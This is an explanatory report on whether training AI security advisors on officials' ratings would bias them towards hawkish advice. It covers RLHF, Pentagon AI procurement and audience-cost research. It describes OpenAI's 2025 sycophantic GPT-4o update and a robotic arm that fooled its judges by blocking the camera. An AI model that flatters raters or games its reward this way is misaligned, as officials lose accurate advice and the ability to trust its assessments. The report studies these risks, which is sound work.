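# National-security officials' approval as a training signal for AI advisors

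## What does it mean to train an AI advisor on officials' approval?

Companies train conversational AI systems partly on people's judgements of which answer to a question is better. An AI advisor is a language model that an official asks for assessments or recommendations on security policy, so national-security officials may be the people who judge its answers. These officials, or the leaders they serve, can lose support at home for looking weak. If that risk leads them to rate tough advice more highly than it deserves, a model trained on their ratings could learn to give tough advice whatever the situation. AI use at this level is already a political issue in Washington. In October 2026 the ranking members of two House committees questioned President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations and requested a closed-door briefing, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform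 military operations questioned by House duo*.

### Two memos on one crisis

Suppose a rival state's patrol ships have stopped a merchant vessel in a disputed strait. An official asks an AI advisor what to do and receives two memos. The first recommends a show of force, sending warships through the strait within three days and announcing it. The second recommends opening a private channel to the rival government and proposing a joint inquiry, while leaving the fleet where it is. Both memos are based on the same intelligence, and both state that nobody knows why the rival acted. The official reads them and marks the memo recommending force as better.

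The official may have had a good reason for the mark. Perhaps a show of force is the best way to prevent a second seizure. But the official may also have imagined defending the other memo at a hearing after the talks had failed, or may simply have liked the more confident prose. In every case, the system records only that the official chose one memo over the other.

In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon imagine a similar scene with human advisers. A national leader hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, and Kahneman and Renshon argue that well-documented errors of judgement will tend to make the hawk more persuasive than the hawk's arguments warrant. The harm in their scene is confined to the decision at hand, but a mark given to an AI advisor can also affect other crises, because a developer may use it to change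 the advice that other officials will get.

The official's click is one example of an approval signal, which is any judgement by officials that can shape a later model. Other examples are a star rating, a complaint to the supplier, and an agency's decision to buy one company's model instead of another's. A purchase influences later models more slowly, though, and provides much less information about any particular memo.

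### From marks to a model

Preference training means training a model to give answers that people, or a model of people's choices, rate highly. Its common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and from examples of well-answered questions. The developer then collects comparisons between answers, uses them to train a reward model, and optimises the original model to score highly on the reward model.

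Each comparison is a mark like the one in the two-memo case, and developers collect thousands of them. They ask for comparisons because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a record of which answer won. The data then omit how strongly the official preferred that answer, as well as the official's reason, which usually was never recorded.

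The reward model is a second model, usually adapted from the first, that takes a question and an answer and produces a single number. Training adjusts it until the winning answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The training data records which answer won but not why, so the model learns whatever features of the text go with winning. If the winning memos were better sourced, good sourcing will raise the score, and if they were also tougher, toughness may raise it too. The trained model can then score memos that no official has read.

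The optimisation stage changes the advisor itself. As OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the company updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Developers limit how far the model can move from its starting behaviour, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Some developers do without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account that shares its main title with Lambert's book, names direct preference optimisation as the best-known method of this kind. This method adjusts the advisor directly from the pairs, so any bias in the marks passes through one fewer stage before it reaches the advisor.

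No one in this process checks whether the winning memo was right. In mathematics, a developer can often do without human opinion because a program can verify the answer, but no such program exists for advice on a crisis in a strait. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative, so a bad memo can win if the other one is worse.

Approval from ordinary users can shift a model's behaviour, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, tending to endorse what users appeared to believe even when they were wrong, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main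 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. A small group of users had tried the new version before launch and liked it. That is to be expected if people like sycophantic answers, and it means that asking the same people whether they are satisfied is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

### Tough words and tough courses

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman defines hawkishness along two dimensions in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy* (2022): how far someone favours military over non-military instruments, and how willing they are to compromise in order to work with other countries. Hawkish advice therefore favours military means and firmness, while dovish advice favours non-military means and compromise. Kahneman and Renshon instead define hawkishness by temperament, as a tendency to be suspicious, hostile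 and aggressive in a conflict and less trusting when a settlement is in view. Their definition may be better for people, but Friedman's is better suited to grading memos, because a memo has no temperament and a reader can see what course it recommends.

Advice that favors military action is usually uncompromising too, but the two dimensions are separate. A memo can recommend harsh sanctions and refuse every concession without proposing any military action. It can also recommend a naval patrol run jointly with the rival, which is both military and cooperative. Hawkishness is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who measures it has to say which dimension they mean.

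A tough recommendation is also different from tough wording. The memo urging talks could declare that the government must bring the rival to the table at once, while the memo urging force could be full of "perhaps" and "on balance." Raters are known to respond to assertive wording. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. If officials rewarded assertive wording but not tougher recommendations, the advisor would sound more certain but recommend the same courses of action. That fault would be much less dangerous in a crisis than a learned preference for tougher action.

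In practice, officials' approval of a memo's prose may be hard to separate from their approval of its policy. Friedman observes that militarised policies are easy to present as standing up to an adversary, while leaders who oppose them risk seeming to back down. If memos that recommend force also tend to be more assertive, officials who give higher marks for assertive prose will also raise the scores of those policies.

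An AI advisor's counsel can be tough in how it describes the problem, as well as in its tone and its recommendation. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) divides an adviser's counsel into supplying information, representing the problem and recommending a policy. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the recommendations under debate were diplomacy, air strikes and a blockade. Representing the problem comes earlier, and the paper's example is whether the conflict in Korea in 1950 was a civil war or an act of communist aggression. An AI advisor that described the stopped vessel as a test of national resolve would have made much of the case for a hawkish response before recommending anything. A comparison that isolates the recommendation has to hold both the tone and the description of the problem fixed.

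### When toughness is a fault

Hawkish advice is sometimes right. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which tests ways of reducing escalation in models' answers, notes that not all escalation is undesirable in real crises. Kahneman and Renshon make a similar concession about their own thesis, citing Europe in the 1930s, when one might wish more politicians had attributed Hitler's actions to his character instead of excusing them as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles. An advisor should recommend force when force is the best course, and one trained never to do so would be dangerous in another way.

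The fault at issue is rewarding answers for toughness regardless of merit. Detecting it requires quality-matched pairs, in which two answers are equal in evidence and reasoning and differ only in how tough a course they recommend. Suppose an official judges a hundred such pairs, drawn from a range of crises in which force is the wiser course about half the time. An official who goes by merit alone should pick the tougher answer about fifty times. If the official picks it sixty-five times, the extra fifteen are reward for toughness. No single choice could reveal this. Kahneman and Renshon face the same limit with historical decisions. They say that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in any given case, so they rely on the judgement of an imagined objective observer.

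Answer length is a familiar parallel. People comparing answers choose the longer one more often, and longer answers do often contain more. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the data. It could do the same with toughness. If tough advice is right often enough for toughness to be some evidence of quality, a reward model should give it some weight, but the marks don't show how much.

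This differs from the better-known cases in which a trained system fools its judges. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which a robotic arm was supposed to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it looked to the people watching as if it had succeeded. The official with the two memos, by contrast, can see exactly what each one recommends and still rate one higher for a reason unrelated to whether it would work.

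A reward for toughness also differs from sycophancy. A sycophantic advisor would give hawkish advice to hawks and dovish advice to doves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, stress that the bias they study follows whatever view the user has expressed, so it does not favour either side of a debate. A reward for toughness would make advice more hawkish for everyone. Even an official who privately prefers talks would mark down a memo urging them, because endorsing it feels risky. If most of the officials rating the advice are already hawks, the two faults will produce much the same advice, and telling them apart would require a record of the raters' own views.

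### Four links, each of which can fail

The conjecture that officials' approval would make an AI advisor hawkish is a chain of separate claims:

1. Leaders pay at home for looking weak.
2. Officials' ratings of advice reflect that cost.
3. Training turns a lean in the ratings into a lean in the model.
4. Officials' judgements reach training at all.

Research in political science supports the claim about leaders. Friedman found that American voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership, even though they show no consistent preference for those positions on their merits. But voters may punish recklessness as well as weakness, and research on audience costs (the approval a leader loses by making a threat and then backing down) suggests that a tough opening move also carries political risks.

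Even if voters punish leaders for seeming cautious, that need not affect how officials rate a memo. Many of the people who would use an AI advisor are career staff who never face voters. Leaders who do face voters might want frank advice in private because they have to look tough in public, and might rate a cautious memo highly if nobody else could see the rating. How private the ratings would be is unsettled. *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) reports that two senior House Democrats have pressed for records of the president's AI use. An official who expects a committee to read the ratings one day may rate memos differently.

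Training on officials' approval might pass any lean in their judgments on to the model. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen with sycophancy, where a bias in raters' comparisons produces a difference in reward that optimisation then amplifies. But a few hundred ratings from officials could have little effect when mixed with many more from other people. Other reward signals could also outweigh them, as OpenAI's main signal apparently outweighed the pull towards sycophancy before the 2025 update.

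The last claim is about company practice, and little public information is available about it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) states that the company built these models on direct feedback from its government customers, but does not say whether the feedback included ratings of advice. Lambert notes that some developers train on the preferences users express in everyday use, while others use them only to compare models.

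The conjecture rests on four claims. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24 per cent. That figure is a little too low for the conjecture itself, because officials could favour tough advice for reasons unrelated to voters. The errors of judgement that Kahneman and Renshon describe would be enough, so the advisor might still turn out hawkish even if the claim about domestic punishment were false.

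The evidence for each link comes from a different field, and no published study appears to have tested the whole chain. Work on AI in simulated crises comes closest, but it tests models that have already been trained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for instance, evaluates what leading models choose in scenarios of escalation, proliferation and arms control, but does not examine how officials would rate those choices. A direct test would ask serving officials to rate pairs of recommendations matched for quality, train one copy of a model on their ratings and another on ratings from people with nothing to lose politically at home, and compare what the two copies recommend in crises that neither has seen.

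## Do officials' judgements reach the training of AI systems today?

US officials' judgements reach the companies that build AI models for them, but no public document shows a company training a model on officials' ratings of policy advice. An official's opinion could also reach a later model through comments that guide a special version, government documents in the training data, or the choice of which company's model to buy. Almost all the public evidence concerns the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

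### Ratings from everyday use

GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for generative AI, would be a very large source of ratings if companies could train on them. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and on August 31, 2026, the department added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The platform has 1.7 million users, out of a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Months earlier, when it had 1.3 million users, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported tens of millions of prompts in the platform's first five months. If users rated one answer in a thousand, that would produce tens of thousands of ratings.

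In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep data from the platform inside the government environment and not to use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models." Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the same promise without the words "public or commercial." Officials' ratings of ChatGPT Mil, such as a thumbs-up, would presumably count as data, so they cannot affect the ChatGPT that everyone else uses if OpenAI keeps its promise.

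A model that only the government can use is not public, and perhaps not commercial either, so OpenAI could train one on officials' ratings without breaking its promise. Nothing suggests that the company chose its wording to allow this, and the promise reads like an ordinary assurance to a customer worried about leaks. It also covers only OpenAI's models, while officials on the same platform can use Gemini and Grok.

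Even if companies did train on these ratings, most of the ratings would have nothing to do with war and peace. A person familiar with how the military uses ChatGPT told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of its work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Ratings of procurement summaries would not teach a model when to send warships. Advice on a crisis would more often belong on the classified networks, which OpenAI's promise about GenAI.mil does not cover. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run AI on those networks. The announcement covers deployment but not training or what happens to users' ratings.

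### Customer feedback and special versions

Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US national-security agencies alone, is the clearest public case of officials' opinions shaping a model. The "direct feedback" behind it may have been complaints, meetings or the results of agencies' own tests rather than ratings of advice. Anthropic lists improvements that suggest practical requests, including a better grasp of intelligence and defence documents, more skill in languages that matter to national security, and fewer refusals when a user brings in classified material. None of these favours one policy over another. But Anthropic also named strategic planning and threat assessment as possible uses, so the same customers could have commented on advice.

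A month later, four companies gained a formal channel for this kind of exchange through contracts with the department. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements, drawing on more than 400 pages that the news outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes under a contract worth up to $200 million, for purposes that included helping the military make decisions. When Anthropic announced its agreement, it named Claude Gov among the products it would bring to the work.

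Under the contracts, the companies brief the department on what their models can do and join it in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. In return, the department may give them benchmark datasets (test questions for scoring a model) and briefings on missions and threats, to inform what they develop. The Pentagon hoped this would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis.

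A benchmark dataset could transmit officials' judgements to a model more effectively than a briefing. If a benchmark includes a question about how to respond to a stopped merchant ship, someone has to decide which recommendation scores well, and a developer who refines a model to score well will reproduce that person's view in the model. It is not publicly known whether the department's benchmarks include such questions.

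OpenAI's contract goes further and lists refining models as a task. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an updated version of the agreement included the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" and defined mission models as models for national-security use with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI replied that the department had proposed the phrase in a draft, but that the company had rejected it and the signed contract does not include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

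The heading appears again in the agreement for classified networks that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026, but the government redacted all the text under it. The agreement also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands and help staff use the system. Those engineers will hear what officers like and dislike about the answers, even if no one records a rating.

Refusing less is different from recommending tougher action. A model that rarely refuses will draft a strike plan when an official asks for one, but it may be no more likely than before to recommend a strike when the official asks what to do. Claude Gov's lower refusal rate still suggests that when government customers dislike a kind of answer, a company may change the model to give that kind of answer less often.

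In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for putting AI tools in operators' hands, "gathering feedback within days not years," and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He was writing about AI tools of every kind, and an update might change only the software around a model. Even so, quick feedback favours judgements that people can make quickly. An official can say the same afternoon whether a memo was helpful, but finding out whether its advice prevented a second seizure could take months.

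Another order in the memo makes special versions harder to build. Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary purchasing criterion. That leaves a company little time to collect officials' reactions to a new model and retrain it. The company could reuse their reactions to the previous model, but otherwise the department would mostly receive models whose preference training relied on other people's ratings.

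### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that, until then, generative models could read classified documents to answer questions but could not learn from them. Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of the model and the data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

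Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. In the article, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, objects that if the whole department used one such model, it could reveal secrets to staff who aren't cleared to know them. Separate models for separate groups would reduce that risk, but each would learn from a narrower set of documents and, perhaps, a narrower set of opinions.

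No public report since March appears to describe training on classified data as under way. The agreements announced in May cover the use of models on classified networks, not their training. As far as the public record shows, the training is still a plan, though the department could have begun without announcing it.

Documents such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments contain no ratings of a model's answers, but they could still carry officials' preferences. Suppose analysts have learned to stress threats because their superiors blame them more for missing a danger than for exaggerating one. A model trained on their assessments would tend to describe adversaries in the same way, even if no official had ever rated its answers. This bias would appear first in how the model describes a problem, and only later, if at all, in what it recommends.

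The secure sites could also make it easier to train models directly on ratings. OpenAI's promise about GenAI.mil does not cover government-only models, which would include a military version trained at those sites.

### What the department pays for

Purchasing is the one way officials' judgements indisputably affect which models the government uses. In the January memo, Hegseth ordered his AI office to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. Decisions about which tools to fund or retire will "principally be made on the basis of these metrics." Usage is an approval signal, since people go back to tools they like. Measuring mission impact might correct for this if it captured whether decisions had improved, but the memo does not define mission impact.

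Usage figures also reflect orders to use AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a December 2025 memo in which Hegseth told everyone in the department to use AI every working day. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Under such rules, high total usage mainly shows compliance. The split between competing models is more informative, because officials who have to use AI can still choose the model whose answers they like most.

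Officials already cite user approval when they compare suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that users of Maven, a military system from Palantir, had liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending the department's earlier decision to change suppliers, so his remark is weak evidence of what users thought. He also gave no sign that users preferred the courses of action ChatGPT recommended.

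The memo also includes an intended safeguard. Hegseth wrote that the department must not employ models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses," and he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a primary procurement criterion. If followed as written, this would rule out rewarding toughness regardless of merit, because an objective advisor would tell an official when talks were the better course, even if the official didn't want to hear it. An executive order of July 2025 had already directed agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Those requirements would also restrain an advisor inclined to overstate a rival's hostility.

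The difficulty is deciding what counts as objective. Hegseth's examples of what to remove were diversity programmes and "social ideology," but a model could be free of both and still exaggerate threats. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes Mark Dalton, a technology-policy director at that free-market think tank, who asked what objectivity would mean "when assessing adversary intentions." Testers can check a missile's range against a record, but nobody has a comparable record of what a rival government intends, so they would have to rely on expert judgement, possibly from the same officials whose lean is in question. Dalton also thought 90 days was unrealistic for such a hard problem.

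The deadline passed on April 9, 2026, and the department does not appear to have published any objectivity benchmark. The closest public step came in March, when the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked for a system that could test each new model against "mission-specific benchmarks," according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). DefenseScoop gives the project's name as MYSTIC DEPOT and calls the system an "evaluation harness." A harness runs tests and records the scores, but someone still has to write the tests, so the request is not evidence that the department has decided how to measure objectivity, though it may have done so in private.

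Hegseth's demand for models without usage limits has had a more visible effect. He ordered that, within 180 days, AI contracts allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not restrict lawful military applications. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the same demand had been the difficult part of bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. When OpenAI announced the deployment in February, it described the models on the platform as supporting all lawful uses. Hegseth's condition had influenced what OpenAI offered before any official on the platform had rated one of its models' answers.

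### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the department shows officials publicly choosing among suppliers. The company wanted its contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on use for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar its models from defence work. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same month. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

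Courts have split over the designation, which the department made under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the case under the other law (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

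The dispute was about limits on what the military may do with Claude. Neither side is on record as complaining that Claude's advice was too dovish. The appeals court's majority did consider the model's behaviour, writing that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security functions. The fear was that Claude would fail to work when needed, not that it would recommend negotiation. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who called the problem with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "ideological." But the official was describing a person and a company, and gave no example of the model's advice.

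Choosing one of four suppliers carries at most two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers, whereas a thousand comparisons between memos can carry up to a thousand bits. The four models also differ in speed, price, contract terms and wording, so a developer could not work out from the loss of a contract alone that its memos had been too mild. Officials would have to tell the company, in a meeting or through a benchmark. It would then have a strong reason to listen, for fear of losing the next contract. No public evidence shows that officials have chosen or dropped a supplier because of the courses of action its model recommended.

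## Are leaders punished at home for looking weak?

Officials' judgements could make an AI advisor more hawkish only if something biases those judgements towards toughness, and the conjecture is that voters do. American voters do penalise some kinds of apparent weakness. They disapprove of a president who threatens another country and then does nothing, and they see candidates with hawkish policies as stronger leaders. But the penalty for an empty threat applies only to leaders who have made one, and it gives leaders as much reason to avoid threats as to carry them out. Voters associate hawkish policies with strength even when no threat has been made, so this association could lead officials to favour the tougher of two memos in almost any crisis.

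### The price of an empty threat

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two losses a leader can suffer by backing down in a crisis. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) restates them. The first is the loss of whatever the dispute was about, which is the same on the first day as after a month of escalation. The second is the loss of standing from retreating after publicly threatening force. The part of this second loss that comes from the leader's own public is the domestic audience cost.

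Fearon wanted to explain why some threats work. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, sets out a simple version of the argument, which fits the merchant ship in the strait. If the home government says nothing, it gets nothing, a payoff of 0. If it issues an ultimatum and the rival gives way, it gets the ship back, a payoff of 1. If the rival refuses, the home leader has to fight or back down. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting is worth −0.3 to the leader because a war would do more harm than the ship is worth. Without an audience cost, backing down is worth 0, so the leader would back down, and the rival knows this and ignores the ultimatum. Now suppose voters would punish a retreat so heavily that it is worth −0.5. The leader would then rather fight than retreat, so the ultimatum becomes believable, and a rival that doesn't want a war over one ship releases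 the ship.

The same punishment can trap a leader. If the rival refuses anyway, the leader now prefers a war worth −0.3 to a retreat worth −0.5, although saying nothing at the start would have avoided both losses. In Fearon's account, war can result when both sides commit themselves this way before either learns how determined the other is.

Audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down from a threat, are hard to find in history because leaders who fear them will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. They will be most careful where voters would react most harshly. The record will then consist mainly of retreats that voters didn't much mind, so a historian who counted how many of those leaders lost office would underestimate the penalty.

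The political scientist Michael Tomz avoided this problem with survey experiments, which he reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In one of them, a representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. In both versions the invader took over its neighbour, so the only difference was the empty threat. Tomz also varied the background at random, including the invader's strength and motives and whether its victory would affect American safety and prosperity.

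Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of how the president had handled the crisis, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that the president stayed out. Tomz estimates the audience cost as the difference, 16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 22. In other experiments, he found that the audience cost was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

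Politicians appear to expect voters to punish empty threats. In 2006 Tomz and three students put nearly the same story to members of the British House of Commons and asked whether most British voters would disapprove. Of the members who read about an empty threat, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. Only 47 members took part, so the gap of 44 points could plausibly be as small as 19 or as large as 66. The members may have overestimated the punishment, since slightly under half of respondents in the American survey disapproved even of the empty threat. The expectation may matter more to the conjecture than the punishment itself, because an official who reads a memo can only guess how voters will react.

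### What the punishment is for

One of Tomz's two presidents threatened force and broke his word, while the other did neither, so some of the 16 points could reflect disapproval of the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the approval a leader loses for threatening force at all a belligerence cost. Their experiment separated it from the approval lost for inconsistency, and they concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

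They also found that the balance varies considerably with a leader's constituency. Hawks tend to worry that a broken threat will damage the country's reputation, while doves are about as worried that belligerence will damage it. A president whose supporters are mostly doves could lose approval by making a threat and then lose more by carrying it out. That president's officials would have a political reason to prefer the milder memo.

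Another explanation is that voters punish incompetence. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, describes experiments he ran with Nicholas Sambanis. They gave some respondents the usual story about a US president and others the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. Respondents disapproved of backing down in both. If Americans disliked empty threats because these damage America's reputation, they should not have minded the foreign leader's. Nomikos takes this as a sign that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, whatever the effect on their own country's reputation.

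He defines competence as a leader's ability to achieve the outcome the audience wants or expects, and he reports that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The usual experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because respondents who read that a president backed down have to guess why. Some will conclude that he learned something about the adversary, and others that he was incompetent.

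To control these guesses, Nomikos and Sambanis told respondents whether the president's advisers in the Pentagon expected an intervention to succeed. When success looked likely, respondents approved less of a president who stayed out, and the gap in approval between staying out and backing down shrank. So voters may punish a leader for passing up a good option, in this case force that seemed likely to work, even if the leader had made no threat. An official who anticipated this would rate the tougher memo more highly when force had good prospects, which is what an official should do anyway. These experiments give little sign that voters also reward toughness when force has poor prospects.

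Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested the matter from the other side in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). If voters value consistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he promised not to invade the South and ordered an attack in Virginia a few months later. The experiment recruited 2,226 people online and used Tomz's story of an invaded neighbour. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either sent them or did not. These are the shares who approved of how the president had handled the situation:

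| President's opening statement | Did not send troops | Sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Threatened to send troops | 29% | 53% |

Voters punished the president more for backing out of a threat than for going to war after promising to stay out. The president lost 22 points for backing out, compared with staying out as promised, and 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out, compared with going to war as threatened.

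In the table, a president who promised peace and stayed out got 51 per cent approval, and one who threatened war and went in got 53 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. These respondents showed no noticeable preference for force in itself. Their approval of it depended on what the president had already said. Sending troops was 24 points more popular than not sending them after a threat, but 10 points less popular after a promise to stay out.

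A president who may have to change course later is therefore safer starting with a statement that the United States will stay out, since 41 per cent approve if the president then goes in, while 29 per cent approve of a president who threatens to act and then backs down. Levy and colleagues are not sure why. Their respondents were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who backed into a war had received new information. They may also have understood "the United States would stay out" to mean only for now, whereas a threat to act if the attack continues makes clear exactly when the president has to act.

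A good reason for retreating changed the result. Some respondents read that the president had dropped the threat after learning that intervention was not in the US interest, and that military experts agreed. Among them, approval rose to 65 per cent, the highest in any of the six groups and 14 points higher than for a president who had stayed out from the start. The same kind of justification raised approval of backing into the war only from 41 to 51 per cent. In a real crisis the opposition would dispute the new information, so 65 per cent is probably too high. Even so, a well-argued memo against force would be very useful politically to a president looking for a way out of a threat.

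Audience costs seem to be smaller in real crises than in surveys. Snyder and Borghard looked for them in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely issue the clear ultimatums that the theory assumes. They prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences," and when they retreat they can say that the rival's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that some minor sanction was the promised response. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs appeared, the public was already hawkish and had usually pressed for the threat. This makes it hard to tell whether voters were punishing the leader for bluffing or for a policy they thought too weak.

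This evidence has the same problem that led Tomz to use surveys, since leaders who feared punishment would have avoided the crises that could reveal it. But it does show that leaders have many ways to escape the penalty. Survey respondents don't see these when they read only that the president "did not send troops".

Audience costs therefore support the conjecture less than they first seem to, because an official who thought only about them would lean towards toughness in some crises and away from it in others. In the strait crisis, audience costs are a reason to prefer the memo that recommends announcing a show of force if the leader has already threatened the rival. If the leader has said nothing yet, they are a reason for caution about that memo, because the announcement would give the leader something to back down from.

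Audience costs could encourage toughness even at the start of a dispute. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated each country's audience costs by fitting a model of repeated crises to the record of interstate disputes. In their model, higher audience costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because its leader will find it hard to retreat and the opponent knows it. But this advantage comes from the threat's effect on the rival, so an official who favoured the threat for that reason would be judging it on its merits.

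### Looking strong without making a threat

Snyder and Borghard accept that a hawkish public can punish a leader for a weak policy even if the leader never threatened anyone. They don't count this punishment as an audience cost because it doesn't come from failing to carry out a threat. It is closer than audience costs to what worries an official choosing between two memos on the first day of a crisis. Friedman goes further and argues that toughness can help a leader even when voters don't want the tougher policy. The leader then has to choose between the policy voters prefer and the one that looks strong, which Friedman calls an issue-image tradeoff.

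Friedman starts from the fact that voters cannot know which crises a president will face. Few Americans who voted in 2000 were thinking about how George W. Bush would respond to an attack on New York. Candidates also cannot say in advance exactly how they would bargain with an adversary, because the adversary would be listening. Voters therefore reasonably judge a candidate's character, and they look for clues in the candidate's policies. One quality they value is strength, which Friedman defines as a disposition to promote national interests vigorously and to avoid backing down when adversaries challenge them. Candidates can easily suggest strength by supporting a hawkish policy. Dick Morris, Bill Clinton's campaign manager in 1996, told Clinton that he wanted to bomb Serbia "to look strong."

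A dovish leader can claim strength too. Joe Biden presented the withdrawal from Afghanistan as proof that he could make hard decisions. But he had to answer the charge of backing down, whereas George W. Bush could describe staying in Iraq as standing up to the enemy.

#### The experiment

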